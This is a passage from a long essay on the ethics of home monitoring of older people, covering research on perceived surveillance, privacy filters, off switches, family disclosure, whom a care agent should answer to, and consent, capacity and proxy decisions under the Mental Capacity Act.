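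In the survey, people who perceived more intensive algorithmic care felt more watched (β = 0.44), felt more strongly that the system was deciding for them (β = 0.40), and reported less autonomy (β = −0.356). If these coefficients are in standard deviations, as is conventional, someone one standard deviation above average on perceived intensity would tend to be about a third of a standard deviation below average on autonomy. This is a moderate association, and many people won't fit it.

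Huang also estimated how much of intensity's effect on autonomy passes through each feeling, by multiplying the link from intensity to the feeling by the link from the feeling to autonomy. The estimates were −0.149 for surveillance and −0.112 for decisional substitution. In the experiment, they were −0.084 and −0.072 respectively. The uncertainty ranges for the two feelings overlap a good deal, so these numbers don't show that surveillance matters more than decisional substitution.

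Digital literacy weakened the link between intensive care and the sense that the system was making the decisions, but had no clear effect on the sense of surveillance. A likely reason is that skill with a device helps people question or override its advice but doesn't make them any less visible to a motion sensor. If so, computer classes won't much help people who mainly dislike being watched.

The correlation in Huang's survey has other possible explanations. Frailty could explain part of it, since frail people may be monitored more intensively and also have less control over their days. People also rated the system, the surveillance and their own autonomy themselves, so someone who dislikes the whole service may rate all three poorly. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because Huang varied the description of the service, but participants only read about it. Together,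 the survey and experiment make a reasonable case that heavily automated care can leave people feeling less in charge. They are weaker evidence about the effects of motion sensors that only produce a summary each Sunday.

### Filters and radar

Designers have tried to address the dislike of cameras in several ways. In *I Don't Want to Become a Number*, Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024) tried out four video filters in Bologna with 13 older people and 16 care professionals and technologists. Two blurred or pixelated the person, a third replaced the person with an avatar in the same pose, and the fourth removed the person from the picture. If the software detected a fall, it showed the unfiltered image. Participants tested this by leaning over as if they were falling.

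The older participants mostly ranked the avatar first. They liked blurring and pixelating least, since they could still recognise themselves. Many ranked complete removal first or second, and about as many ranked it last. Ginevra, who was 86, asked, "How do I know that it is really working?" When the screen shows an empty room, the system is still processing the image of the person being filmed, but she can't tell that from the screen, or whether the system is protecting her or has broken down.

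Nearly all the older participants welcomed the fall override, even in bathrooms and bedrooms. They seemed less bothered by an observer seeing them on the floor after a fall than on an ordinary day. Most said they would accept the system, often on conditions such as keeping it out of certain rooms. Two thought it offered more privacy than they needed. Only Maria, aged 87, rejected it outright, saying she wanted "more doctors, not cameras". The sessions lasted 45 to 90 minutes, so these are first impressions, and participants may have been polite because the researchers had built the system themselves.

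An occupational therapist in the study pointed out that no such filter hides people's identities from their family. If you put the camera in your parents' house, you know who the two avatars are. The filter hides their bodies but not what they are doing or when, so it eases the worry about physical privacy but leaves most of the worry about informational privacy.

Many of the people with mild cognitive impairment in *I had eyes on me to help me* had worried about the monitoring device seeing them undressed, but the worry soon faded once they understood that it showed them as silhouettes. One 73-year-old man felt that tracking his walking in real time "steps on your privacy a little", but he had no concerns about how the device collected the data.

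Radar should ease the worry about being seen naked at least as well, since it produces no images. But if people judge monitors mainly by whether they produce images, they may object less to radar than to a camera even when the radar collects more about their health, such as how they breathe at night. A home that chooses radar to spare residents embarrassment still has to tell them what the radar records.

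### The off switch

An off switch addresses control more directly. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, by Berridge, Porwal and colleagues, surveyed 825 American adults in June 2020, 496 of them over 64. Most were fairly open to monitoring by the person who would look after them. About 71 per cent were at least somewhat comfortable with that person tracking their location while they drove, and 58 per cent with audio recording at home to catch early changes in brain health. Women were less comfortable than men with the audio recording. The survey then asked how important various controls would be.

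| Control | Rated very or extremely important |
|---|---|
| Pausing a device when they want privacy | 94% |
| Controlling when a video-call robot is on | 88% |
| Trying a technology before deciding to keep it | 84% |
| Reminders of what information it collects | 76% |
| Check-ins about whether they have changed their mind | 67% |

The 94 per cent figure probably overstates demand for a pause button, because people could ask for one in the survey without paying for it or giving up any safety. The sample was also unusual, since 96 per cent were white, about three quarters had a college degree, and nearly all used a computer every day. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat "I would be comfortable with that" as consent to a device with no pause button. Younger participants cared more about these controls than older ones, which counts against the common assumption that the next generation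 of old people won't mind being monitored.

Products for older people seldom let users pause them, according to Berridge and colleagues. Companies worry that users, especially those with dementia, would forget to switch the device back on. The researchers suggest a timer that restarts the device and a signal when it does. A timer seems useful for someone who wants half an hour alone in the bathroom, but less so for someone who no longer remembers that the sensor is there and so can't choose to pause it.

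People also have to believe that the off switch works. One of the technologists in Bologna proposed a slider that physically covers the camera lens, so anyone could see it was blocked. For radar or a router that senses motion, the only option as simple is to unplug the device. A pause also leaves a gap in the record. If Ruth switches off her sensors on Friday night and her daughter asks about it on Sunday, Ruth has kept the details private but still has to explain the gap.

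### People who accept or welcome monitoring

Some older people see monitoring as a form of company. Antonella, a 69-year-old in the Bologna study, said she would feel more connected because "someone is watching over me". But Gabriela, 73, wondered whether the same system meant that nobody would come to look after her.

Others compare the sensors with the help they would otherwise need. Clients in *Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place*, a study in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, had few privacy concerns. One felt safer with the system, recalling a time when certain caretakers had a key to everybody's door. ARIIA reports that older people considered a monitored home more private than a care facility. Staff in the nursing homes with cameras said that residents could find an in-person check more intrusive than the camera. Staff have an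 interest in saying so because the cameras save them trips to residents' rooms, but residents could plausibly prefer not to be woken.

Some people put up with monitoring for their relatives' sake. A 79-year-old man with a brain injury, a participant in *Experiences with home monitoring technology in older adults with traumatic brain injury*, complained about "all this spying" and wondered, as he passed the sensors, whether they were hatching a plot. He stayed in the study partly because the sensors reassured his family. A 67-year-old woman in the same study also valued her children's peace of mind, but the sensors didn't bother her at all. Both appeared to accept monitoring, though only the woman was at ease with it. Older people can also accept monitoring to avoid conflict, and relatives tend to like these products more than they do. The gap is widest for monitoring features such as cameras,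 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AgeTech Sector Report* (2026).

People's circumstances can matter as much as their temperament. Residents in *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities* (2026) tolerated cameras because they had become less mobile and now lived where care staff were on hand. They said they would not have agreed to cameras in their former homes. Some objected even in the facility. One resident mentioned living there voluntarily and paying rent, and didn't want to pay for an alarm "that constantly monitors what I do".

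## Who learns what: family, care workers and visitors

Older people who are happy to share information with their families may still want to keep some of it private. Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, surveyed 112 people aged 50 and over in the New York area and held group discussions with them about sensors that take no pictures. About 81 per cent were willing to share the data with family regularly. But in the discussions, participants feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving their homes, and they didn't want their families to know "when they are entertaining". The researchers couldn't match survey answers to comments in the discussions, but since most people were willing to share, many of those who were worried probably were too.

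### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means deciding who learns which fact. Without lying to anyone, Ruth might tell her sister that she is seeing someone, tell her neighbour that she can no longer lift the bins, and mention neither to her daughter.

A shared activity summary takes this choice away, even if the company's security is perfect and only relatives read it. If Ruth's son asks to receive the Sunday summary too, Ruth can agree or refuse, but she can't choose which facts he gets. The software includes whatever looks unusual or informative. It has no record of what Ruth wants each relative to know, so it may mention the Thursday evening visitor she wants only her sister to hear about. Keeping quiet also becomes harder. If Ruth tells her daughter that she had a dull week and the summary mentions a visitor, she has to explain why she left him out.

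The company could send each relative a different version, and an assistant that saves facts could limit which users can retrieve them. This would give Ruth back some of the choice, but she would have to guess in advance what her sensors might reveal, and her children could still tell each other what they learned.

### Secrets kept from sons and daughters

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) studied how people with early cognitive decline manage who learns what about them without an AI assistant. They interviewed ten Americans aged 64 to 86 from poorer neighbourhoods, each together with one unpaid caregiver. Each pair gave three interviews about a week apart. The first took around 90 minutes in one of their homes and covered their routines and who helped with what. The other two took half an hour each and covered what had happened to the week's plans.

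The older people mostly organised their own care. They spread small requests among many neighbours and friends, and told each helper only what the task required. A neighbour who drove someone to an appointment would typically learn the time and place but not the reason. Many participants told neighbours about needs that they hid from their adult children. An outsider might not have guessed what they would share, and with whom. One person left cheques, cash and a note of personal details on a table by the front door for the neighbours who went to the bank for her.

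An 86-year-old woman had the most elaborate secret. She used a power wheelchair, had a catheter and needed help getting dressed every day. Her next-door neighbour came over in the morning to help her put on her trousers, and a couple of other friends also helped, so she left her front door unlocked for them. She worked to keep all this from her son, who had a full-time job and three college-age children. She said she had always been independent and tried not to call him more than she had to, though he sometimes got cross with her for not calling enough.

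A contact sensor on her door and a motion sensor in her bedroom could have revealed her neighbours' visits to her son within a week. The summary would only have had to mention that someone came in at about eight each morning, followed by movement in the bedroom. Her son might have reacted kindly, or even been relieved, but she would still have lost the arrangement she had made, which let her neighbours see her undressed while her son thought she was managing.

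Caregivers also keep secrets from the people they care for. A 64-year-old man proudly showed the interviewers his phone alarms and dozens of notes while his wife mouthed "no". She later whispered that he often missed essential things and that she quietly did them for him. A shared log of missed tasks would have revealed what she had chosen not to tell him.

Ten pairs are too few to show how common such secrets are. The participants reported their own decline, and only one had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment and none with dementia. Only one of the ten caregivers was an adult child. The 86-year-old woman took part with a friend, so the study lacks her son's account, including whether he already knew. Lee and colleagues also deployed no agent and deliberately didn't ask people to imagine living with one. Their study shows what a monitoring system might disrupt, but not how people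 would adapt to it.

### Whom the assistant works for

If Ruth wants the assistant to keep something quiet and her daughter asks it a direct question, it can't satisfy both. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) call the underlying issue agent affiliation, meaning whom the agent works for. In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, they showed 38 participants short illustrated stories about imaginary agents and asked how each agent should behave. In one story, an agent goes to an appointment with an older woman, and her son later asks it about the visit. The participants were 18 healthy older people, plus 10 people in the early stages of decline and their caregivers.

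Participants expected the agent to start by working for the older person and gradually shift towards the caregivers as that person declined. They expected it eventually to make decisions much as the caregivers did. Participants with children expected the shift to favour their children, while those without children were more willing to hand control to the agent.

This is a sensible expectation, but it leaves open when the shift should happen and who should decide that it has. Ruth loses words and misses appointments, but she has no diagnosis and manages her own life. If the assistant starts answering to her daughter and nobody tells Ruth, she will keep confiding in it as though it still answered to her. The researchers list both the signals for a shift and ways of announcing it as future work.

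*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025), a second study by largely the same team, found people divided over what an agent should report. It used similar stories with 16 healthy older people and nine pairs, each made up of a person with memory problems and a caregiver. A 71-year-old woman with memory problems worried that the agent could "rat you out" if her children asked about her driving. A 69-year-old man, also with memory problems, felt that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know". Caregivers wanted to control who else found out. One man, whose father had lost the ability to manage his finances, would have wanted to be the only person the agent told. That would have spared his father some embarrassment, but nobody else would have known about the problem.

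Other participants hoped that an agent would stand up for them against their families. One described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid of losing her son's love if she found another lawyer. The participant thought that an agent could take the friend's side, and that the son couldn't accuse it of acting for her boyfriend. But if the agent's affiliation shifted as expected, it might be working for the son by the time she most needed an advocate.

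One healthy woman of 80 trusted an agent more than a son because it would be "simply telling you stuff that happened". But accurate summaries can be incomplete, as they were for an older woman in Li and colleagues' study, whose summaries left out most of her dog walks. People may also judge an imaginary agent more generously than a real one that has just reported on them. Chang and colleagues changed their wording from "AI" and "agents" to "bot" because people with memory problems reacted badly to the original terms in early tests.

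### Why mothers and their children disagree

For *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed ten mothers who received Meals on Wheels and, separately, one adult child of each. They described three technologies and asked each interviewee whether they would consider them for the mother, now or in the future.

| Technology | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
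|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras running all day | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Mothers and their children differed little over location tracking, but they disagreed about cameras. Whenever a mother and child disagreed about a device, the child was the one who liked it. Both generations meant much the same thing by privacy, such as being alone and not feeling watched, but they disagreed about whether the devices would take it away. The three children who were already considering a camera all said it wouldn't affect their mother's privacy at all. Their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy.

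All ten children doubted that their mothers would understand how the technologies worked, but every mother understood them well enough to explain them in her own words. Seven of the children didn't think it was important for their mothers to understand fully, and nine were confident they could persuade them to accept the technologies. One said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." If that is true, a mother's eventual agreement is weak evidence that she wants the device.

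Most of the mothers worried about keeping romantic relationships private. One, who told the researcher at the end of the interview that she was in love, said that children might think a woman her age was crazy for being in love, and might disapprove if she loved another woman.

Berridge and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different risks and benefits that monitoring has for parents and children. Ruth's daughter gets the reassurance without having sensors in her own bathroom. Some of the children in Berridge and Wetle's study recognized this difference. One wanted monitoring as a caregiver but said they would not want it in their mother's place. A son thought his mother could be persuaded, but said that for himself in old age it would be "too much even for the right purposes".

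The study was small and included no fathers. Meals on Wheels also left out anyone who seemed to have dementia or cognitive decline, and nobody in the study used the devices. Children's views also differ. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of only children, one participant saw no need to protect privacy between relatives, while many others thought a parent's wishes should come first, even where they expected the parent to object. One said constant monitoring would be like living in a boarding school.

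### The case for telling the family

Hiding a need for help can be dangerous. The 86-year-old woman got her help by leaving her front door unlocked. Lee and colleagues also visited homes where people walked along narrow paths between piles of belongings, and met people who skipped meals, put off bathing and cancelled doctors' appointments. None of the caregivers commented on what was being neglected. Some may not have noticed a gradual change in someone they saw nearly every day. The researchers concluded that asking for so little help made participants more likely to have to leave their homes, the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

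They therefore suggest that an agent could act as an "early noticer". At first it would tell a nearby friend only what the friend needed to know to help, and later it might send distant relatives a brief summary. Participants already did part of this themselves, but here the agent would choose the recipients.

Decline is easier to hide from a distance. Some caregivers in Schoenfeld and colleagues' discussions had kept in touch with relatives by video during the pandemic. When they visited in person, the decline surprised them. They said that "much was masked by only seeing my relative from the waist up".

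Relatives who provide care have their own claim to information. KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera* describes Dian Wurdock, an 88-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who walked out of her son's house barefoot on a rainy Michigan night. Her son happened to wake up and found her. Her daughter later installed nine motion sensors and was able to get some sleep. Privacy would clearly be a poor reason to keep Wurdock's walks from her daughter. Wurdock didn't know where she was going, and a relative who has to fetch her needs to know within minutes that she has left.

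That is a very good argument for an alert when the front door opens at night, but a weaker one for logging every visit to the kitchen or for sending the alert to relatives who live too far away to help. More information also doesn't always lead to more care. The same article cites English research in which a man who had visited his father every weekend came less often once his father wore a fall detector. Another participant was reassured by sensor data that seemed to show her father moving around the house, until she realised that the sensors were picking up his dog.

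### Roommates, visitors and paid carers

A sensor in a shared room monitors people who never agreed to it. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a study of people caring for relatives with mild cognitive impairment, one caregiver said that surveillance the community had installed to stop their father from getting lost also captured the living room and recorded the rest of the family. Another participant had put a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable, as her son, watching her change clothes. Participants in Schoenfeld and colleagues' discussions wanted to be able to turn sensors off when grandchildren or guests came, but guests can only ask for that if someone tells them about the sensors.

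Paid carers have less choice than guests, because they may have to turn down a job to avoid being recorded. The audio pods sold to home-care agencies pick up the carer as well as the client, and bedroom radar can show whether a carer has turned a patient. Levy, Kilgour and Berridge warn that family cameras in nursing homes create new privacy risks for care workers and roommates as well as for residents. A camera meant to protect one resident may also pick up a roommate's conversations. Even for the resident who wants it, the camera also records help with dressing, family visits and private talks with a doctor, according to a 2020 NCEA factsheet.

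Families install these cameras because some carers mistreat people. KFF Health News reports on a family who saw and heard an aide berate their mother and handle her roughly while dressing her. Another aide woke her for breakfast and left, although she couldn't open the heavy door of her apartment herself. Her daughter helped found a group that successfully lobbied for a Minnesota law allowing cameras in residents' rooms. An aide's wish not to be filmed counts for little against evidence like that, but it counts for more when nobody suspects mistreatment and a manager wants to review footage of every shift.

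### Laws on recording other people

In the United States, state privacy laws typically require consent from the person in an audio or video recording, according to KFF Health News. It is much less clear whether collecting activity data from sensors requires consent. Federal law allows a private conversation to be recorded with one participant's consent, but some states, including California, require everyone's. So Ruth's agreement might cover her own chat with a visitor in one state but not in another. It wouldn't cover two visitors talking in the kitchen after she has gone to bed. Buying the speaker doesn't give her daughter the right to consent for any of them.

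Nursing homes have more specific rules. By NCEA's count, nine states had allowed cameras in residents' rooms by 2020 if the resident and any roommate consented. Rhode Island joined them on 30 January 2025 with a law that also covers assisted living (Hall Render, *Rhode Island Law Update*, 2025). In the Virginia Administrative Code, *Electronic monitoring in resident rooms* requires a signed request from the resident or a legal representative, and a roommate's written consent to visual recording. A 2025 Florida bill would have let roommates set conditions on the camera's use, so a roommate might have been able to ask for it to be off while she dressed. Legislators introduced more bills in 2026, including Florida's *HB 651* and Arizona's *HB 2914*.

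These laws require consent from the people who live in the room. Care workers and visitors may get a notice, but it gives them no say. Courts don't always require everyone's consent either. ElderLawAnswers' *The Rise of 'Granny Cams' in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a case in which a son obtained footage after his father reported "strange things" at a facility. The court admitted the footage, although not everyone involved had explicitly consented.

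Ireland puts more of the duty on the care provider. *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (Michael, 2026) reported in September that residential care services there will have to declare where and why they use CCTV, and review all the technologies they already have. The requirements come from a Mental Health Commission code of conduct and Data Protection Commission guidance. A declaration helps visitors who wouldn't have noticed the camera, but it doesn't by itself let anyone refuse to be recorded. Rules for residential services wouldn't cover Ruth's house. For private homes, the Data Protection Commission's *Guidance on the use of Domestic CCTV* accepts health and safety as a legitimate reason for cameras but warns that they can raise concerns.

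### When a relative is the danger

Passwords and encryption keep strangers out, but an abusive relative may be the person who set the password. Suppose Ruth's nephew takes money from her and also manages her monitoring account. He can see when she goes out and when someone visits. If she complains about him, he can produce six months of records showing restless nights as evidence that she is confused.

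Berridge and colleagues apply the research term "intimate threats", meaning dangers that come from people close to the victim, to eldercare technology. They cite an ethnography of people with dementia and their caregivers, which found that using sensors and fall detectors led caregivers to restrict movement, take away privileges and visit less. Frightened caregivers could do this without meaning any harm, so the finding is better evidence of overreach than of abuse. It doesn't show how often abusive relatives use these systems.

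Even without abuse, a relative's access can make it harder for an older person to seek help. The woman whose son had changed her will was already afraid to look for another lawyer. If her son had also received a summary of her visitors and outings, she could hardly have met a lawyer without him finding out.

Monitoring can also protect people from their relatives. In one of Chang and colleagues' stories, an agent tells an older woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums of money. The warning helps only if it reaches the woman or someone she trusts. The camera that exposed the rough aide worked because the family, rather than the aide, had the footage. If the niece ran the agent's account, she would be the first to learn that the agent had noticed. Ruth could guard against this by naming a second person, outside the family if she prefers, to receive alerts about money or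 injuries. But that person would also learn things Ruth might have preferred to keep private.

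## Consent when memory or judgement is failing

Ruth can choose who receives alerts about her money because she can still make that kind of decision. But she is losing words and missing appointments, so her daughter might wonder whether Ruth's agreement to the sensors is meaningful now, or still will be in two years. The monitoring company's position is that it may monitor Ruth because she signed a form.

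Consent is valid when a person able to make the decision understands what they are agreeing to and agrees freely. It covers only what they agreed to, and they can withdraw it. A signature is often good evidence of such consent. But it justifies the monitoring only if Ruth understood the form, signed it freely, agreed to what the system does now as well as what it did when she signed, and can still change her mind.

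### Capacity for a particular decision

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice by any means. Failing any one of these is enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way.

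Under the Mental Capacity Act, everyone is assumed to have capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and nobody may treat Ruth as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her do so. An unwise choice, her age or a diagnosis is not enough on its own to prove that she lacks capacity. So if Ruth refuses sensors after a fall, her daughter can't treat the refusal itself as proof that she is unable to decide.

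*Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, explains that capacity can vary with the type of decision and when it is made. Ruth can look at a motion sensor in her hall and picture her daughter reading that she was up at two. She might not be able to weigh up a clause that lets the company share "de-identified" records with its partners, because it is more abstract. An infection or a bad night could also leave her muddled on Monday and clear again by Friday. Anyone deciding for her under the Mental Capacity Act has to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. Installing sensors is seldom urgent, so the consent form can usually wait until she is clear again.

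Official notes on the Mental Capacity Act call its test "functional", meaning that it looks at how the person makes the decision in question. Some proposed products would test general cognition instead. IEEE AgeTech, a site run by an engineering association, describes consent tools that give the user a brief cognitive check and pass the decision to someone else if the score is too low. A general score can't show whether Ruth understands what a hall sensor does. If she scores low, that might be a reason to talk to her, but not a good reason to leave her out of the decision. The check would also screen her for cognitive decline, which needs its own consent.

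### What Ruth understood

Asking Ruth to explain the system in her own words tests her understanding better than asking for her signature. Relatives can't reliably predict how well she will explain it. Berridge and Wetle found this even with mothers who had no apparent cognitive decline.

Consent shouldn't require complete understanding, since few adults of any age read the terms of what they install. A fair standard would demand no more of Ruth than of her daughter. Ruth needs to know that her daughter will read about her nights and may act on what she reads, but not how the software calculates a standard deviation. A form that mentions only "motion sensors" leaves out the Sunday summary, which may be the part Ruth cares about most.

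### When the only alternative is a care home

Suppose Ruth signs because her daughter has told her she will have to move into a care home if she doesn't. Her consent can still be valid, because people often consent when all their options are bad. A patient who agrees to an amputation because the alternative is death has still consented. If Ruth's daughter is exhausted and can't carry on without some help, Ruth needs to know that. The care home is then a foreseeable consequence of refusing, and she would be less informed if no one mentioned it.

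Whether the statement is true matters more. If a pendant or a phone call every morning would do nearly as well, Ruth signed on the basis of false information, even if her daughter believed it. And if Ruth has the capacity to decide where she lives, her daughter has no power under the Act to move her. Similarly, when it comes to filming in a care home, nobody can override the wishes of a resident who has capacity, according to *CCTV in care homes*, a guide for families.

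Public budgets sometimes limit the options. Mind points out that the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity in England and Wales, can choose only among options that the local authority or the health service will pay for. Suppose the council will fund sensors or a care home for Ruth, but not a night-time carer. Her consent to the sensors may be valid, but it shows only that she prefers them to the care home, and the council would be wrong to count it as evidence that older people like monitoring.

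The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care in England, expects providers that use surveillance to document that refusing consent will not disadvantage anyone. A care home would struggle to document this honestly if it admitted only people who accept radar in the bedroom.

### An update that adds conversation summaries

Ruth agreed to motion sensing. A year later, an update lets the same system summarise what her kitchen speaker picks up, and the Sunday email now includes a paragraph about her conversations. The company points to a line in the original form that allows it to "improve and add features".

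The company can reasonably make small changes without asking again, since a service couldn't run if every security fix needed a new signature. But the new feature collects a different type of information, including the words of visitors, who have their own claim to be asked. Under contextual integrity, that makes it a new flow of information, which Ruth's agreement to the old one doesn't cover. The clause about new features does little to change this, because it didn't describe this feature.

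A workable rule is to ask Ruth again whenever an update changes what the system captures, what it infers, who receives the results or how long the company keeps them. For other changes, telling her is enough. IEEE AgeTech recommends a separate switch for each type of data and "just-in-time" consent, in which a short explanation appears before the user turns on a new feature. Both ideas are sensible, but if the prompt appears on the phone of the daughter who pays the bill, the daughter will be consenting in Ruth's place. The feature should stay off until someone has asked Ruth, and if she refuses it, she should keep the service she already has.

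### When Ruth forgets the sensors

Ruth might also forget the sensors even if nothing about them changes. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia*, a position paper, lists this among the main ethical problems. Over time, people with dementia may no longer know that a device is there, what it is for, or that it collects data about them.

Forgetting doesn't cancel consent by itself. Under the Act, people who can retain the relevant information only for a short time may still have the capacity to decide. If Ruth follows the explanation at three o'clock, thinks it over and gives her reasons, her decision can be valid even if she has forgotten it by dinner. Most people forget things they have agreed to, and consent to surgery remains valid while the patient is under anaesthetic.

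But an operation is over in hours, and the patient usually learns about it afterwards. Monitoring can go on for years, and Ruth can withdraw from it only if she knows it is happening. Once she has forgotten the sensors, the fact that she doesn't object is no longer evidence that she accepts them.

The obvious remedy is to ask again. *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?*, a trial protocol, treated consent as a process and planned for researchers to seek it again each time they contacted a participant for data. If Ruth gives the same answer in several conversations without remembering the earlier ones, her answer is good evidence of what she wants. But if she is shocked each time to learn about the sensors, the consent she signed earlier shouldn't count for much.

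Asking Ruth for consent repeatedly has drawbacks, though. Each conversation may remind her that her memory is failing, and a determined relative gets several chances to change her mind after she refuses. Setting the dates in advance helps, as does letting a refusal stand for as long as consent would. A small sign beside each sensor could inform her between conversations, although she may stop noticing it.

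### The unplugged sensor

Now suppose Ruth has advanced dementia and can't understand what the sensors do, even with help. Every few days she unplugs one. She can't give legal consent, but she can still show agreement (assent) or refusal (dissent) through what she says and does.

Ruth's daughter first has to find out why Ruth unplugs the sensors. Ruth may dislike being watched, but a sensor's light may also be keeping her awake, or she may have unplugged everything at bedtime for sixty years. Covering the light or moving the sensor to another socket would solve the last two problems. If Ruth says that someone is spying on her, or unplugs the sensors but leaves the lamp plugged in, she is probably objecting to the monitoring.

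Under the Act, her objection doesn't settle the matter. Whoever decides for her has to act in her best interests and consider her past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and the views of the people who care for her. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, argues that carers should normally accept a refusal. Carers may eventually have to press someone to eat, wash or take medicine because these are essential, but most assistive technology is only a useful extra, so it justifies less pressure. That seems right for a sensor that counts bathroom visits. It is less convincing for a door alert for someone who walks out barefoot on cold nights, and Nordgren does allow more pressure to use fall detectors when people fall very often.

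Nordgren lists eight ways of responding to a refusal, ranging from better information through persuasion, nudges and rewards to deception and coercion. One of the milder methods is to rephrase the question, for example by calling a safety alarm "just a test" and inviting the person to try it. Nordgren regards this as fully respectful of autonomy, but the description is false if the family means to keep the alarm. In the example of deception, carers install a floor with hidden fall sensors and tell the resident only that it is a nicer floor. Nordgren thinks deception might be justified for some people who fall very frequently, but doubts that it could justify hiding a GPS tracker in someone's clothes, because a carer could go with them instead. This argument applies only when a carer is available to go with the person.

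The Act's rules on restraint wouldn't help Ruth much. Restraint means using or threatening force to do something a person resists, or restricting their movement, and it is allowed only if it is necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to that harm. Holding Ruth's wrist while plugging the sensor back in would count as restraint, but hiding another sensor behind the wardrobe would not, even though it defeats her refusal more completely. Hiding the sensor would still have to be in her best interests. For care services, CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service* describes hidden cameras and microphones as appropriate only in rare circumstances, for a pressing reason and a short time.

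### Contentment and consent

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled that adults who lack the legal capacity to decide where they live may still give or withhold "valid consent" to confinement if they have a basic awareness of their situation and can communicate whether they are happy with it (*A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, 2026). The court also held that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The ruling overturned a 2014 decision that was usually read as treating a lack of capacity as a lack of valid consent.

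In *Supreme Court decision brings the end of Cheshire West with immediate effect*, the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland (2026) welcomed the judgment, arguing that capacity is a spectrum. Three charities that took part in the case called the judgment "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*). Their alarm is understandable, because people who count as consenting can lose the independent checks the law requires when someone is deprived of liberty.

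A monitoring company couldn't use the ruling to claim that a contented resident has consented to data collection. The ruling concerns physical confinement, and the judges distinguished this kind of consent from the consent needed to waive a right. In a passage reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, they named electronic monitoring among the measures that carers can overuse, misuse or abuse. A resident also can't show whether she is happy with a radar in her room if she doesn't know it is there.

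The guidance that followed is still useful for monitoring. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026), in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, tells staff that compliance isn't automatically consent and suggests they ask themselves how they know what the person understands and wants. It lists things that can stop people expressing their wishes, including sedating medication, fear of the consequences and not wanting to be a burden. Any of these could explain why someone sits quietly in front of a camera.

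Ruth showed what she wants much more clearly by unplugging the bathroom sensor than she would have by staying silent. Her daughter should probably leave it unplugged and, if Ruth has begun to go out at night, keep only an alert on the front door. If Ruth removes the alert too, no one should put it back unless the danger outside is serious.

### Proxies

A proxy decides on behalf of someone who lacks capacity for that decision. A daughter who knows that her mother has always hated fuss will usually do this better than a company, but buying the sensors or holding the password doesn't make her a proxy. In England and Wales, a person can appoint an attorney while they still have capacity, and a court can appoint a deputy. Otherwise, carers may act in what they reasonably believe to be the person's best interests.

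The main objection to proxy consent is that a proxy may weigh privacy and safety differently from the person being monitored. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany, using illustrated stories about a GPS bracelet, a camera system that detects negative emotions and alerts caregivers, and a device that helps people dress. People with dementia generally rated privacy highly, and some would have accepted less safety to keep it. Some caregivers were willing to restrict privacy for safety. One man with dementia said that a bracelet wearer who kept going to a lake he had been told to avoid would "certainly be reproached afterwards".

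The two groups' views did overlap. Some people with dementia didn't want the independence the bracelet offered, because they feared accidents, and many caregivers defended the right to be angry without a machine intervening. Nearly all the participants with dementia were in the early stages, and most had never used the devices. The study gives a good reason not to assume that relatives share the person's priorities, but it can't show how well relatives would decide for someone with advanced dementia.

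Research on voice assistants relies heavily on carers' reports. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* (Salai, Kirton and colleagues, 2022) drew on two small British studies. One family carer had linked a sensor to Alexa so that the speaker in the living room announced, "Ben is getting up out of bed." Before that, she would find out he had been up by stepping in urine. A professional described a woman who told her family she had taken her tablets when she hadn't. An Alexa device with a screen let them drop in by video and watch her take them.

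Both arrangements met a real need, but the study doesn't report whether Ben or the woman agreed to them, or what they thought. Only two people with dementia took part in the group interviews. The team also tested a system of spoken prompts for a week in the home of a woman with severe dementia. Her son agreed to take part himself and acted as her consultee, meaning the researchers consulted him about her participation because she couldn't consent. He was probably the best person to ask, since he stayed with her in the mornings and evenings, but he also stood to gain if the system made caring for her easier.

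Ruth could reduce this conflict by choosing a proxy who doesn't receive the summaries, such as her sister. Her sister would know less about the daily work of looking after Ruth, so she would have to listen to Ruth's daughter before deciding.

### Advance instructions

An advance instruction records what Ruth wants while she can still decide. Her daughter then has to guess less, and others can check a proxy's decisions against the instruction. Under the Act, anyone who later decides for Ruth must consider a relevant written statement but doesn't have to follow it.

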